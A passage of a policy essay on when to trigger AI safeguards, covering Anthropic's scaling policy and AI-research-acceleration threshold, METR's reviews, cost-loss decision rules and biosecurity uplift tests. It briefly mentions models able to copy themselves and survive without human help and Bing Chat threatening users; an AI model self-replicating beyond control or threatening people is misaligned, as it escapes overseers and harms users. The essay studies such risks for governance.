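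A model that reaches a very low trigger, such as one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level, may do nothing that worries anyone, so the developer would be paying for safeguards based on an extrapolation. Existing models may already be above that level, in which case the trigger has fired and the developer can only respond faster or slow development.

### Where a policy fails and where the decision falls due

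Planners who adapt coasts and rivers to climate change have worked on the same problem for longer. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013), by Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, describes a way of planning for an uncertain future and illustrates it with water management in the Rhine delta. It uses the term "adaptation tipping point" for the conditions under which a policy no longer meets its objectives. The decision to replace the policy has to come before that point, by at least as long as the replacement takes to plan and build.

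Suppose a sea wall can cope with a rise of 50 centimetres and would take 20 years to replace (the numbers are invented). If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, it will rise 10 centimetres during the work, so the decision to replace the wall must be made by the time the sea has risen 40 centimetres. At 10 millimetres a year, the buffer doubles to 20 centimetres and the decision must be made by 30. Speed has a larger effect when an ability grows exponentially, because doubling the growth rate squares the fraction of the dangerous level at which the trigger must fire, so that one eighth becomes one sixty-fourth.

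Planners who disagree about whether the sea will rise 50 centimetres by 2060 or by 2100 can still agree that a sea wall will fail at that level. If-then commitments similarly let officials agree on a point of danger without agreeing on when AI will reach it. But officials can't decide where to set the trigger without some view of how fast AI is progressing, which is part of what they disagree about. They can agree to measure the speed of progress and move the trigger when it changes.

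It is difficult to measure the speed of change early enough to act on it. River floods vary so much from year to year that a real trend may take decades to show in the records. In a 2018 paper on monitoring for the Dutch Delta Programme, Haasnoot and two colleagues assessed possible warning signals partly on whether they were timely, reliable and convincing. A long flood record would be convincing, but planners who waited for it might miss the deadline for their decision.

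A lagging indicator, such as a flood record, changes only after the development it tracks, while a leading indicator changes beforehand. Scores on released models are lagging indicators of AI progress because the research behind a model is finished before outsiders can test it. Measurements from training runs still under way, or of how much research AI systems are doing, can give earlier notice but are harder to interpret.

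### What Anthropic's original buffer was worth

The time covered by the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy depends on how fast effective compute grows. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, effective compute doubles every 3.8 months, and a sixfold buffer lasts just under 10 months.

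Anthropic planned to test only at every fourfold increase in effective compute, so a test might come when a model was just a factor of 1.5 short of the dangerous level, leaving a little over 2 months. If progress were twice as fast, about 1 month would remain. The tests would also happen sooner, but hiring security staff or rebuilding a data centre would take as long as before.

Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024. It now asks staff for informal estimates of how further development will affect a model's performance, because it considers the science of evaluation too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. The same revision allowed six months of improvements after a model's main training to accumulate between full assessments, up from three, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over good ones. Both reasons are sensible, but testing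 less often lengthens the detection delay, even if the tests are better, and without a stated buffer an outsider can't calculate how much time the policy is meant to provide.

Another change by Anthropic fits the timing condition better. The company had treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify them. It kept that level as a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing and faster preparation. A false alarm at a checkpoint wastes only some staff time, so a developer can set the checkpoint at a low level of ability.

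### A trigger for faster AI research

If AI systems sped up AI research, they would shorten the lead time of every other trigger. Anthropic has had a threshold for such a speed-up since October 2024 and has rewritten it several times, most recently in July 2026. The company says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A model can meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. "Dramatic acceleration" also meets the threshold, even without full automation. This requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, compared with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts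 for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years' worth of normal progress in one year. In its example, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold, so its doubling time would fall from 3.8 months to 1.9. This is almost exactly the change in the worked example above, where the trigger had to move from one eighth of the dangerous level to one sixty-fourth.

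For the other triggers, though, the cause of the speed-up doesn't matter. Extra computing power alone could double the rate and shorten every buffer just as much, without meeting this threshold. The July revision also clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI was greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing it enough to keep overall progress steady. Anthropic reasonably wants to detect when AI systems start improving their successors faster and faster, but a developer that wants to keep its buffers adequate also needs a simpler rule for resetting them whenever progress speeds up.

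A doubling of progress is also a late sign that research has accelerated. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Capabilities depend on computing power as well as on the algorithms that researchers improve. In Anthropic's illustration, if computing power still grew only threefold in a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times more efficient to reach 81-fold growth, three times the usual pace of algorithmic progress. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so their own work would have to speed up more than threefold. Cotra estimates a factor of roughly 4 to 9, and perhaps 10 once the easiest ideas have gone.

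Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a broadly similar estimate in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*: if researchers work four times as fast, progress is about 1.75 times as fast. A trigger based on researchers' speed could therefore fire well before progress had doubled. But their speed is very hard to measure. Redwood's best guess, held with low confidence, was that the true speed-up at the time was about 1.55 times. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff put it at about 12 times on average, though METR treated this as very loose evidence.

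### From the February report to the November filings

Anthropic's evidence on this threshold changed a good deal during 2026. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used models. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate because the survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because later evidence suggested that the model could not do the research, but it asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators.

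The next risk report appeared in August and covered models up to 15 July. By then, according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests had "saturated", meaning that models scored too well for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, and wrote in the public version that its leading indicators pointed to less than a twofold acceleration.

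The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR, which had access to the private report, calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". When a threshold is at 2, rounding can determine whether the public thinks a company is safely below it or almost at it.

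Anthropic next described its position to investors. On 26 October it applied to sell shares to the public, in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and it amended the document twice in the following fifteen days. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the three versions:

| Filing | What Anthropic wrote about acceleration |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred |
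| 2 November | It had in the past failed to identify one until afterwards, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

The second version is the most revealing about timing because Anthropic now acknowledged that it had recognised an acceleration only in retrospect. This goes further than the routine prospectus warning that a company might notice something late. Anthropic also explained that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators. The delay occurred even though the company had more data about its own research than anyone else and a policy describing what to look for.

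In the third version, Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. It removed a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded the threshold. The day before, it had published a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment concerns one model, while the determination concerns the direction of the company's research. Two days after the third filing, Zinner could find no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

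Under the policy, Anthropic's plans for this threshold include ambitious security research projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development that AI systems would search for threats, and systematic checks of its models' behaviour. This work takes a long time, which is a good reason to begin before a model crosses the threshold. The plans also include outside review of the company's risk reports, but the section requiring a full outside review applies to heavily redacted reports covering a model that has itself crossed the threshold. On a literal reading, a determination about future models would not trigger that requirement.

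### What METR found and could not publish

METR published two documents on 5 November, between the second and third filings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the "early warning threshold". Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by then.

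The other document covered a longer investigation. METR's team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is a composite score from many benchmarks, which rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Anthropic's progress had also been relatively slow for a while before late 2025, so the later increase may look larger than it was. Anthropic's policy tries to avoid this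 kind of error by requiring a comparison with the company's fastest earlier period.

The size of the buffer depends heavily on whether the true factor is 1.3 or 3. Suppose a dangerous ability used to double every 4 months, the response takes 12 months, and the ability's growth speeds up in line with overall progress. The trigger would then need to be set at about 1/15 of the dangerous level if progress is 1.3 times as fast, and at 1/512 if it is 3 times as fast. Most people would regard an estimate of 1.3 to 3 as fairly informative, but it still leaves the right trigger level uncertain by a factor of more than 30.

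METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up in October 2026 to AI. Cotra, who did not work on the project, read the public report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold.

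In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. METR could describe its conclusions and list the important types of evidence it had to leave out, but it says readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

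Anthropic redacted the details because they could help other developers accelerate. This concern is partly commercial, but it also affects safety because faster progress elsewhere would shorten lead times for everyone, so publishing the evidence for this trigger could make the danger arrive sooner. Showing the evidence to an independent evaluator is a reasonable compromise if the evaluator can report freely on what it saw, but METR could do so only in part.

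### Acting on an expectation

A trigger based on expectation gives a company more time to act. Suppose a company releases a model every 4 months and needs three models to be sure that the trend has changed, so that observation alone would take a year. If abilities double every 2 months during that year, they will have grown 64-fold before anyone is sure. A company that can forecast its next model well enough to act one model sooner would act two doublings earlier.

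Even outsiders who follow the field closely would have been late if they relied on public evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that data on released models alone could show a single jump with no lasting change of pace. Adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change look more likely. Only Anthropic and an evaluator it chose to admit had the data on unreleased models.

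The weakness is that the trigger now depends on a forecast, and forecasts in this area have a mixed record. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. People also disagree about what a given measurement implies for the future. METR had already studied this problem in a pilot, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), in which 8 specialists and 10 forecasters with strong track records predicted what would follow from several hypothetical test results.

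Outsiders can test little of Anthropic's determination. The filing does not specify the future models, the size of the expected acceleration or the date by which it should appear. METR saw forecasts of a future model's performance but could not publish them. If the acceleration doesn't come, it will be hard to tell whether Anthropic forecast badly or its safeguards and other decisions changed the outcome. The company also has mixed incentives. Fast progress may appeal to investors, but meeting a safety threshold brings extra work and scrutiny.

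The risk of a wrong forecast is a poor reason to rely on observation alone. Anthropic's rule applies if the company observes *or* expects a doubling, so a forecast can only bring the date forward. If the company forecasts too little acceleration, it must still act when the doubling shows up in its data. An unjustified forecast would cause a false alarm, which is tolerable if the first measures are better logs and more security research, but much less tolerable if they are a long halt to development. According to the policy, it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

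If outsiders can't check forecasts when they are made, they could also check them later. Anthropic could give METR its predictions before each model is finished, and METR could report afterwards how accurate they were, without revealing the details. After a few models, this would show whether the company tended to expect too much or too little.

That would still leave open how confident Anthropic has to be, because the policy attaches no probability to the word "expect". METR thought it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold, but most of the researchers leaned the other way. A rule that required only a plausible crossing would have applied to those models almost four months before the November determination, but not if it had required a probable one.

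## How much evidence should be enough to act

A company that has to act on what it expects needs some idea of how likely a harm must be before it acts. No single probability threshold suits every case, because weak evidence can justify a minor precaution but not a burdensome one. The right threshold also depends on how much a response could still achieve after the first harm, and this factor alone can change the threshold severalfold.

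### A rule for acting before the harm

Suppose a government is considering a safeguard against a danger that may not exist. It can act now, or it can wait and act only if a first harm shows that the danger is real. The choice depends on six quantities:

- p, the probability that the danger is real
- L, the loss if the danger is real and nobody ever responds
- C, the cost of acting now
- C′, the cost of acting after the first harm
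- r, the share of L that acting now would avert
- w, the share of L that acting after the first harm would avert

If the government acts now, it pays C in every case. If the danger is real, society also suffers the part of L that the safeguard fails to avert, so the expected cost is C + p(1 − r)L. If the government waits, it pays nothing unless the danger is real, but then it pays C′ and society loses (1 − w)L. The expected cost of waiting is p(C′ + (1 − w)L). Acting now is cheaper if

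p > C / ((r − w)L + C′).

Weather forecasters have used a simpler version, the cost-loss model, since the 1950s. A farmer should protect a crop from frost if the probability of frost is higher than the cost of protection divided by the value of the crop. The model assumes that protection always works and that the farmer can do nothing after a frost.

Once an AI harm has occurred, people might still be able to do a great deal to limit the damage, or almost nothing. Suppose a danger would cause $1,000 billion of damage, and a safeguard costs $10 billion whenever the government adopts it and averts 80 percent of the damage if adopted now. The table shows how likely the danger has to be before acting now is the cheaper choice.

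| Share of the loss that a late response averts | Probability needed to act now |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 2.4% |
| 70% | 9% |
| 75% | 17% |
| 79% | 50% |
| 80% | 100% |

In the last row, a late response works as well as an early one and costs the same, so there is no reason to act before the harm. The case for a proactive trigger therefore depends on how much a late response can still save. Two officials could agree that a danger is 5 percent likely and agree on the damage it would do, yet rightly reach opposite decisions because one thinks a late response would avert 70 percent of the damage and the other thinks it would avert none. More evidence about the probability would end their disagreement only if it moved the estimate below 1.2 percent or above 9 percent.

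A late response achieves least when the damage continues after its source is removed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that shutting down an AI system may prevent further damage but does not reverse effects that have already spread to other systems. A developer can't recall stolen model weights the way a bank can refund a fraudulent payment.

A more expensive safeguard requires stronger evidence. If the safeguard were a long halt to development that cost $100 billion instead of $10 billion, the 9 percent in the table would rise to 50 percent and the 1.2 percent to 11 percent. The same test result might therefore justify better security but not a halt, so a policy with several responses needs a different standard of evidence for each. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly distinguishes between areas of policy. It recommends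 basing security and safety measures mainly on the capabilities AI systems have demonstrated, without waiting for widespread use, while taking account of the practical barriers an attacker would face. For employment, it argues for building support for workers before mass job losses occur.

### What a test is worth

Suppose officials think there is a 5 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. They have a test that detects 80 percent of dangerous models but raises a false alarm for 10 percent of harmless ones. Among 1,000 such models, the test would catch 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and raise a false alarm for 95 of the 950 harmless ones. An alarm therefore raises the probability of danger to 40 in 135, or about 30 percent, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to 10 in 865, or about 1.2 percent.

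If a late response would avert 70 percent of the loss, officials should act only when the probability of harm is above 9 percent. Without the test, they would wait, at an expected cost of $15.5 billion. Acting only if the test raises an alarm would lower the expected cost to about $12.5 billion. The test is therefore worth up to about $3 billion, even though the evidence so far does not justify the safeguard itself.

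This is why Helm-Burger distinguishes calls for tests from calls for restrictions. Someone who thinks a danger is unlikely can consistently oppose restrictions and still fund tests for it. Helm-Burger would set the testing budget by asking how likely the problem is, how much early detection would help, how often the test would be wrong and how much more accurate extra funding would make it. The first three correspond to p, r − w and the two error rates in the example.

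If a late response would avert nothing, the same test is worth only about half a billion dollars. The starting probability of 5 percent is already well above the 1.2 percent needed to act, and a reassuring result lowers it to just below that level. Officials in that position should adopt the safeguard straight away, without waiting for an alarm, and use testing to decide whether to keep it.

### False alarms and missed warnings

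About 70 percent of the alarms in this example are false, but officials should still act on them, whether a late response would avert 70 percent of the loss or none of it. Acting on a false alarm wastes the $10 billion cost of the safeguard. Missing a real warning costs an extra $100 billion in the first case and an extra $800 billion in the second.

Test designers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Suppose a lower threshold for flagging models would detect 95 percent of dangerous models but also flag 30 percent of harmless ones. The table compares the average loss from both kinds of error for each model tested.

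| | 80% detected, 10% false alarms | 95% detected, 30% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Late response averts 70% | $1.95 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Late response averts nothing | $8.95 billion | $4.85 billion |

The more sensitive test is worse for dangers that people can mostly deal with afterwards, but much better for dangers that they cannot. A developer who uses the same threshold for every danger will probably be too cautious about some and too relaxed about others.

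These figures treat each alarm separately, but a false alarm can affect how people respond to the next one. With a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, a developer that tests ten harmless models has a 65 percent chance of at least one false alarm. If staff respond by ignoring half of all alarms, a test that detects 80 percent of dangerous models will protect against only 40 percent of them. Developers can limit this problem by choosing a first response that requires little work, as Anthropic does with its checkpoints, so that people don't lose much patience over a false alarm.

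### Cash before a flood in Bangladesh

Disaster relief has a working example of a trigger with a cheap first step. In 2020, the United Nations tried sending money to poor families along the Jamuna River in northern Bangladesh when a flood was forecast, instead of waiting for the flood. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the results.

The agencies had agreed the triggers, the plan and the funding in advance. On 4 July, forecasts showed a more than 50 percent chance of a roughly one-in-five-year flood. This triggered preparations, and the World Food Programme began phoning families to check their details. On 11 July, a five-day forecast showed the river rising to at least 0.85 metres above the official danger level, which released the money. The programme sent 23,434 households enough money for about two weeks of food. More than half of them received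 it on 14 July, three days before the predicted peak at the main gauging station. In the previous severe flood, in 2019, comparable aid arrived 100 days after the peak.

The emergency left no time for a randomised experiment. To save time, the programme had used only one mobile-payment company, so families on the same aid lists who had no active account with it received nothing. Ten to 12 weeks later, Pople and colleagues surveyed 6,803 households selected for the money and 2,235 that had missed out. The groups were similar in most respects, but those who missed out had slightly less schooling and may have differed in other ways the survey did not measure.

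The benefits were mostly modest. Children in the households selected for the money were 5 percent more likely to have eaten three meals the day before the survey. Selected families were 23 percent more likely to have evacuated livestock, and they lost fewer animals. In a later survey, they were 62 percent less likely to recall an adult going a whole day without food during the flood. Their life satisfaction was about 19 percent higher, though still very low. The money did not clearly improve the overall quality of adults' diets or reduce how much families borrowed.

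This is good evidence about r in the decision rule but weaker evidence about w, because the study compares early money with no money. Aid arriving in October clearly could not have prevented some of the harm, such as families going without food in July. But households paid on 30 July, after the river's main peak, did about as well on most measures as those paid on 14 July. The study is therefore stronger evidence for paying within weeks instead of months than for paying before the water peaks.

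The two-step trigger also limited the harm a false alarm could do. If the forecast had changed after 4 July, the programme would have wasted some phone calls, but families would have had no failed warning to remember, because it had not told them a flood was coming. Aid workers call acting on a false alarm "acting in vain". At the second step this would have cost more, but it would have been only partly in vain, because the money would still have gone to very poor people. The evaluation covers a single flood, which did come, so it can't show how often the trigger would misfire. River forecasters can also check their methods against decades of past floods, but AI evaluators have no record of past catastrophes to check theirs against.

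### What the rule leaves out

The probability, p, is the hardest input to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can put a meaningful number on the risk of an AI catastrophe, and the rule does not produce one. But the rule does reduce the precision needed, since an official who can't choose between 3 percent and 30 percent can still act if the threshold is only 1.2 percent. An official who refuses to estimate the probability still has to decide whether to act, and in effect treats the probability as above or below the threshold.

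The rule also adds up costs as if one person bore them all. In practice, a developer and its customers pay for most safeguards, while the people who would suffer from an attack may never have used the product. The rule counts a dollar lost in a catastrophe the same as a dollar lost in a small accident, although many people would pay extra to avoid ruin. It treats the danger as either real or not, when it could be real but much smaller than feared. It assumes that a safeguard adopted now will be ready in time. Finally, it compares only acting today with acting after the first harm, but a government could also wait six months for a better test.

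### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Much of the public argument about standards of evidence began in 2024 with SB 1047, a California bill that would have required large developers to write and follow safety plans for catastrophic risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes an open letter from Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, who objected that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that policy had to rest on "empirical evidence and science", but he also said that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public.

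Shortly before the veto, seventeen researchers raised a more careful version of the same concern in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). The paper argued that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence, because major laws based on a poor understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. It also called for researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. That is a sensible way to estimate L, since a safeguard on AI cannot prevent harm that would have happened without AI.

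Their statement called for an early-warning system that combined laboratory tests with monitoring of released models, and for a blueprint that matched possible conditions to policy responses. The conditions could be capabilities or demonstrated harms, so the blueprint could include both proactive and reactive triggers and did not require waiting until people got hurt. A commentary in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, notes that this closely resembles an if-then commitment. It also suggests testing the sincerity of people who demand more evidence by asking them what evidence would be enough.

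Newsom then commissioned a report on how California should govern AI, and Rishi Bommasani became one of its two lead writers. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) accept many kinds of evidence besides observed harm, including simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies. They note that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm.

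One comparison is with the early internet. Researchers had described its security weaknesses long before 1988, when a student's program copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. Policymakers dealt with individual incidents and left the underlying design largely alone. The design later became much harder to change, so in the rule's terms, acting late had greater drawbacks.

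The other comparisons concern industries that concealed evidence. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and tobacco companies' own research found the same link, but the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each packet. In 1968, a report for the American Petroleum Institute warned that carbon dioxide from fuel could melt ice caps and raise sea levels, but oil companies kept describing the science as speculative. The California report does not attribute similar motives to AI companies.

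Casper and colleagues are less reserved, arguing that industries facing regulation have repeatedly used calls for more research to delay it. They print three unattributed quotations together to show how alike such calls can sound. The quotations come from 1965 testimony on tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action and the 2024 letter about SB 1047. Casper and colleagues also criticise the seventeen researchers because the statement did not disclose that five of them had ties to companies.

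Requests for more evidence of AI risks can resemble the arguments tobacco and oil companies used to delay regulation. That is a reason to check who benefits from delay, but it doesn't show that a particular request is mistaken. The tobacco and oil companies hid or disputed strong evidence that already existed, while much of the evidence about the worst AI risks does not exist yet. The two histories are therefore a better argument for forcing companies to disclose what they know than for acting on less evidence.

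A stronger part of their argument is that the available evidence is biased. Researchers study what they can easily measure, and companies publish what suits them. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of the cause. Lawyers even advise companies against writing down dangers, because the documents could be used against them in a lawsuit. Bengio and colleagues, who describe the "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and too late, also attribute it partly to developers' control of information. Waiting for more evidence will not resolve the dilemma if nobody is required to produce it.

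Casper and colleagues separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to hurry with process rules, such as registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They list fifteen such measures. By their count in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom each had only one fully in place, a government AI institute.

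The decision rule supports this distinction because process rules cost relatively little and make tests more informative. In the earlier example, raising the detection rate from 80 to 95 percent without adding false alarms would save an average of $0.75 billion per model if a late response averts 70 percent of the loss, and $6 billion if it averts none. Opponents worry that reporting rules lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. That is a fair reply, but it assumes lawmakers read the reports accurately.

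The two sides disagree less than their language suggests, since both would require more evidence for a restriction than for a reporting duty. But if we consider only how committal a policy is, we account for C, the top of the fraction, and ignore the bottom. A measure with a high C may still deserve a low standard of evidence if the loss is very large and a late response would prevent little of it.

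### Growing harm and the precautionary principle

Some harms grow so fast that a short delay makes them much worse. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, study systems in which one failure sets off others, as when a power cut disables the internet connections that engineers need to restore the power. They argue that in such systems the harm from delay often multiplies, while the burden of acting early tends only to add up. If damage doubles every day and a precaution costs a fixed amount per day, starting ten days too early wastes ten days of spending, while starting ten days too late makes the damage about 1,000 times larger.

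They conclude that regulators may need to act on incomplete results, for instance by tightening safety standards when interim tests reveal a dangerous ability. They compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which is most effective early on, when officials have the least information. OpenAI's new rule on pausing after severe alerts follows similar reasoning inside a company.

The argument depends on harm spreading, and Kolt and colleagues leave it to later work to establish which AI systems are connected closely enough for this to happen. The argument is more convincing for software that controls power grids than for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. The drawbacks of acting early can also spread, since a restriction that delays one discovery may delay all the research that would have built on it.

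The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to write caution about uncertain harms into policy. Under the mild version in the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage just because full scientific certainty is lacking. Stronger versions require anyone who wants to do something risky to prove first that it is safe.

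The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance because every option carries risks. A regulator that keeps a new drug off the market until it is certain the drug is safe protects people from side effects, but patients who needed the drug may die. Applied consistently, the principle would forbid both approving the drug and withholding it. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice some dangers and overlook others. An AI regulator, for example, could fixate on engineered pandemics and forget the vaccines that a delayed model might have helped develop.

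This objection is serious against requiring proof of safety everywhere, but much weaker against the decision rule, which counts lost benefits as part of C. Sunstein supports a narrower principle for catastrophes. He would accept special precautions if the worst outcome is bad enough and people cannot assign it a reliable probability, provided that the precautions are not too costly and do not create comparable dangers.

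Very large losses are a problem for the rule, because the probability needed to act shrinks towards zero as L grows. If the loss in the example were a million times larger and a late response averted nothing, a probability of about one in 80 million would justify spending $10 billion. Anyone able to imagine a big enough disaster could then demand almost any precaution. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Bostrom illustrates the problem with an unarmed mugger who talks Blaise Pascal out of his wallet by promising an absurdly large reward.

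Philosophers have not agreed on a solution. Some would ignore probabilities below a certain level, but any such level is arbitrary. The mugger's argument is also weakened by the tiny chance that the precaution itself might cause a disaster or prevent someone from averting one. Requiring a trigger offers some practical protection. If a danger had a starting probability of one in a million, an alarm from the test described above would raise it only to about eight in a million. A warning would need to be more than 1,000 times stronger to reach a 1.2 percent threshold for acting. This protection works only if officials choose the starting probability without regard to how frightening the story is.

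### Which choice can be undone

Early regulation can outlast the reason for it, partly because companies that have paid to comply may defend a rule that keeps out competitors. If a safeguard meant for one year stays in force for five, its cost in the example rises from $10 billion to $50 billion, and the probability needed to justify acting rises from 9 percent to 33 percent. A law that expires unless legislators renew it would keep the cost closer to the original estimate, although they may renew it out of habit.

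In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that if one choice is irreversible and better information is coming, the choice that can still be changed has extra value. Economists now call this option value.

Suppose a dam is equally likely to be worth $20 million or minus $16 million, and a study will show which within a year. Building the dam now has an expected value of $2 million. Waiting for the study and building only if the dam proves to be worth $20 million has an expected value of $10 million, minus the cost of a year's delay. The extra value comes entirely from being able to avoid the bad outcome, so it does not depend on risk aversion.

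People can use this argument about option value on either side of the AI debate. A developer that publishes a model's weights can never withdraw them, which is a reason to delay publication while testers learn more. An opponent of regulation can reply that lawmakers should also wait, because a new agency or licensing system is hard to remove. Climate economists face the same conflict, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and nobody can recover the money spent on an unnecessary power plant.

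The decision on each measure therefore depends on whether acting or waiting would be harder to reverse. A three-month delay to a release is easy to end, but a permanent ban or a large new agency is hard to undo. Waiting to keep options open also helps only if the information arrives before the irreversible event. If only an attack could show whether a model is dangerous, waiting for that evidence preserves no options for the people the attack would harm. If nobody runs tests or collects reports in the meantime, a government that waits a year will face the same choice with no better evidence.

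## Whether capability tests can supply the early sign

A proactive trigger depends on a test that can reveal a danger before it hurts anyone. Biological weapons are the best case for judging whether such tests exist, because the tests for them are more developed than those for any other catastrophic risk from AI. Most of these tests are meant to measure uplift, the change in what people can do when they have access to AI.

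The cheapest capability tests grade a model's answers to questions, but the most informative ones place novices in a laboratory for weeks. In the table below, a high score is always evidence of danger.

| Test | What a high score can show | What a low score can show |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for the model | The model has relevant knowledge, which may not help a novice in practice | The model is unlikely to be a competent adviser |
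| Comparison with experts | The model can answer questions that normally take years of training | Experts still have an advantage over the model |
| Uplift trial on written plans | Novices plan better with the model than without it, though their plans might fail | The model adds little to what novices can plan with a search engine |
| Uplift trial in a laboratory | Novices can do practical work with the model that they could not do without it | The model adds little for those people and those tasks |

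A low score in either kind of trial means this only if the trial has enough participants, because a small trial can easily miss a real effect.

### Questions and expert comparisons

For several years, until early 2025, developers could rely on low scores in quick tests to rule out the danger. One of the organisers of the laboratory trial described below, writing for METR (2026), recalls that OpenAI's o3 model at that point outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

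Beating experts is stronger evidence than a high score alone, because it shows the questions were hard for people who do the work. But experts also wrote the questions, whereas a novice would have to know what to ask and notice when the answer was wrong.

Harder tests can make low scores informative again. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can design complete experiments in molecular cloning, a standard technique for copying and combining pieces of DNA. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6 percent overall, and only 27 percent of its protocols passed. It rarely lacked basic knowledge, but its plans tended to fail because of mistakes that an experienced biologist would routinely catch. This is reassuring about novices but much less so about trained people. The model also solved 36 of the 50 protocol tasks at least once in ten attempts, so a user who could pick out the good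 attempts would get passing protocols for far more than 27 percent of the tasks.

### Novices working at a computer

An uplift trial adds a control group. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who could use several leading models with novices who had only the internet. Participants worked on problems from eight test sets relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, which is a large effect, about a 3.5-fold increase. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 percent interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but those figures are odds ratios, not ratios of accuracy.

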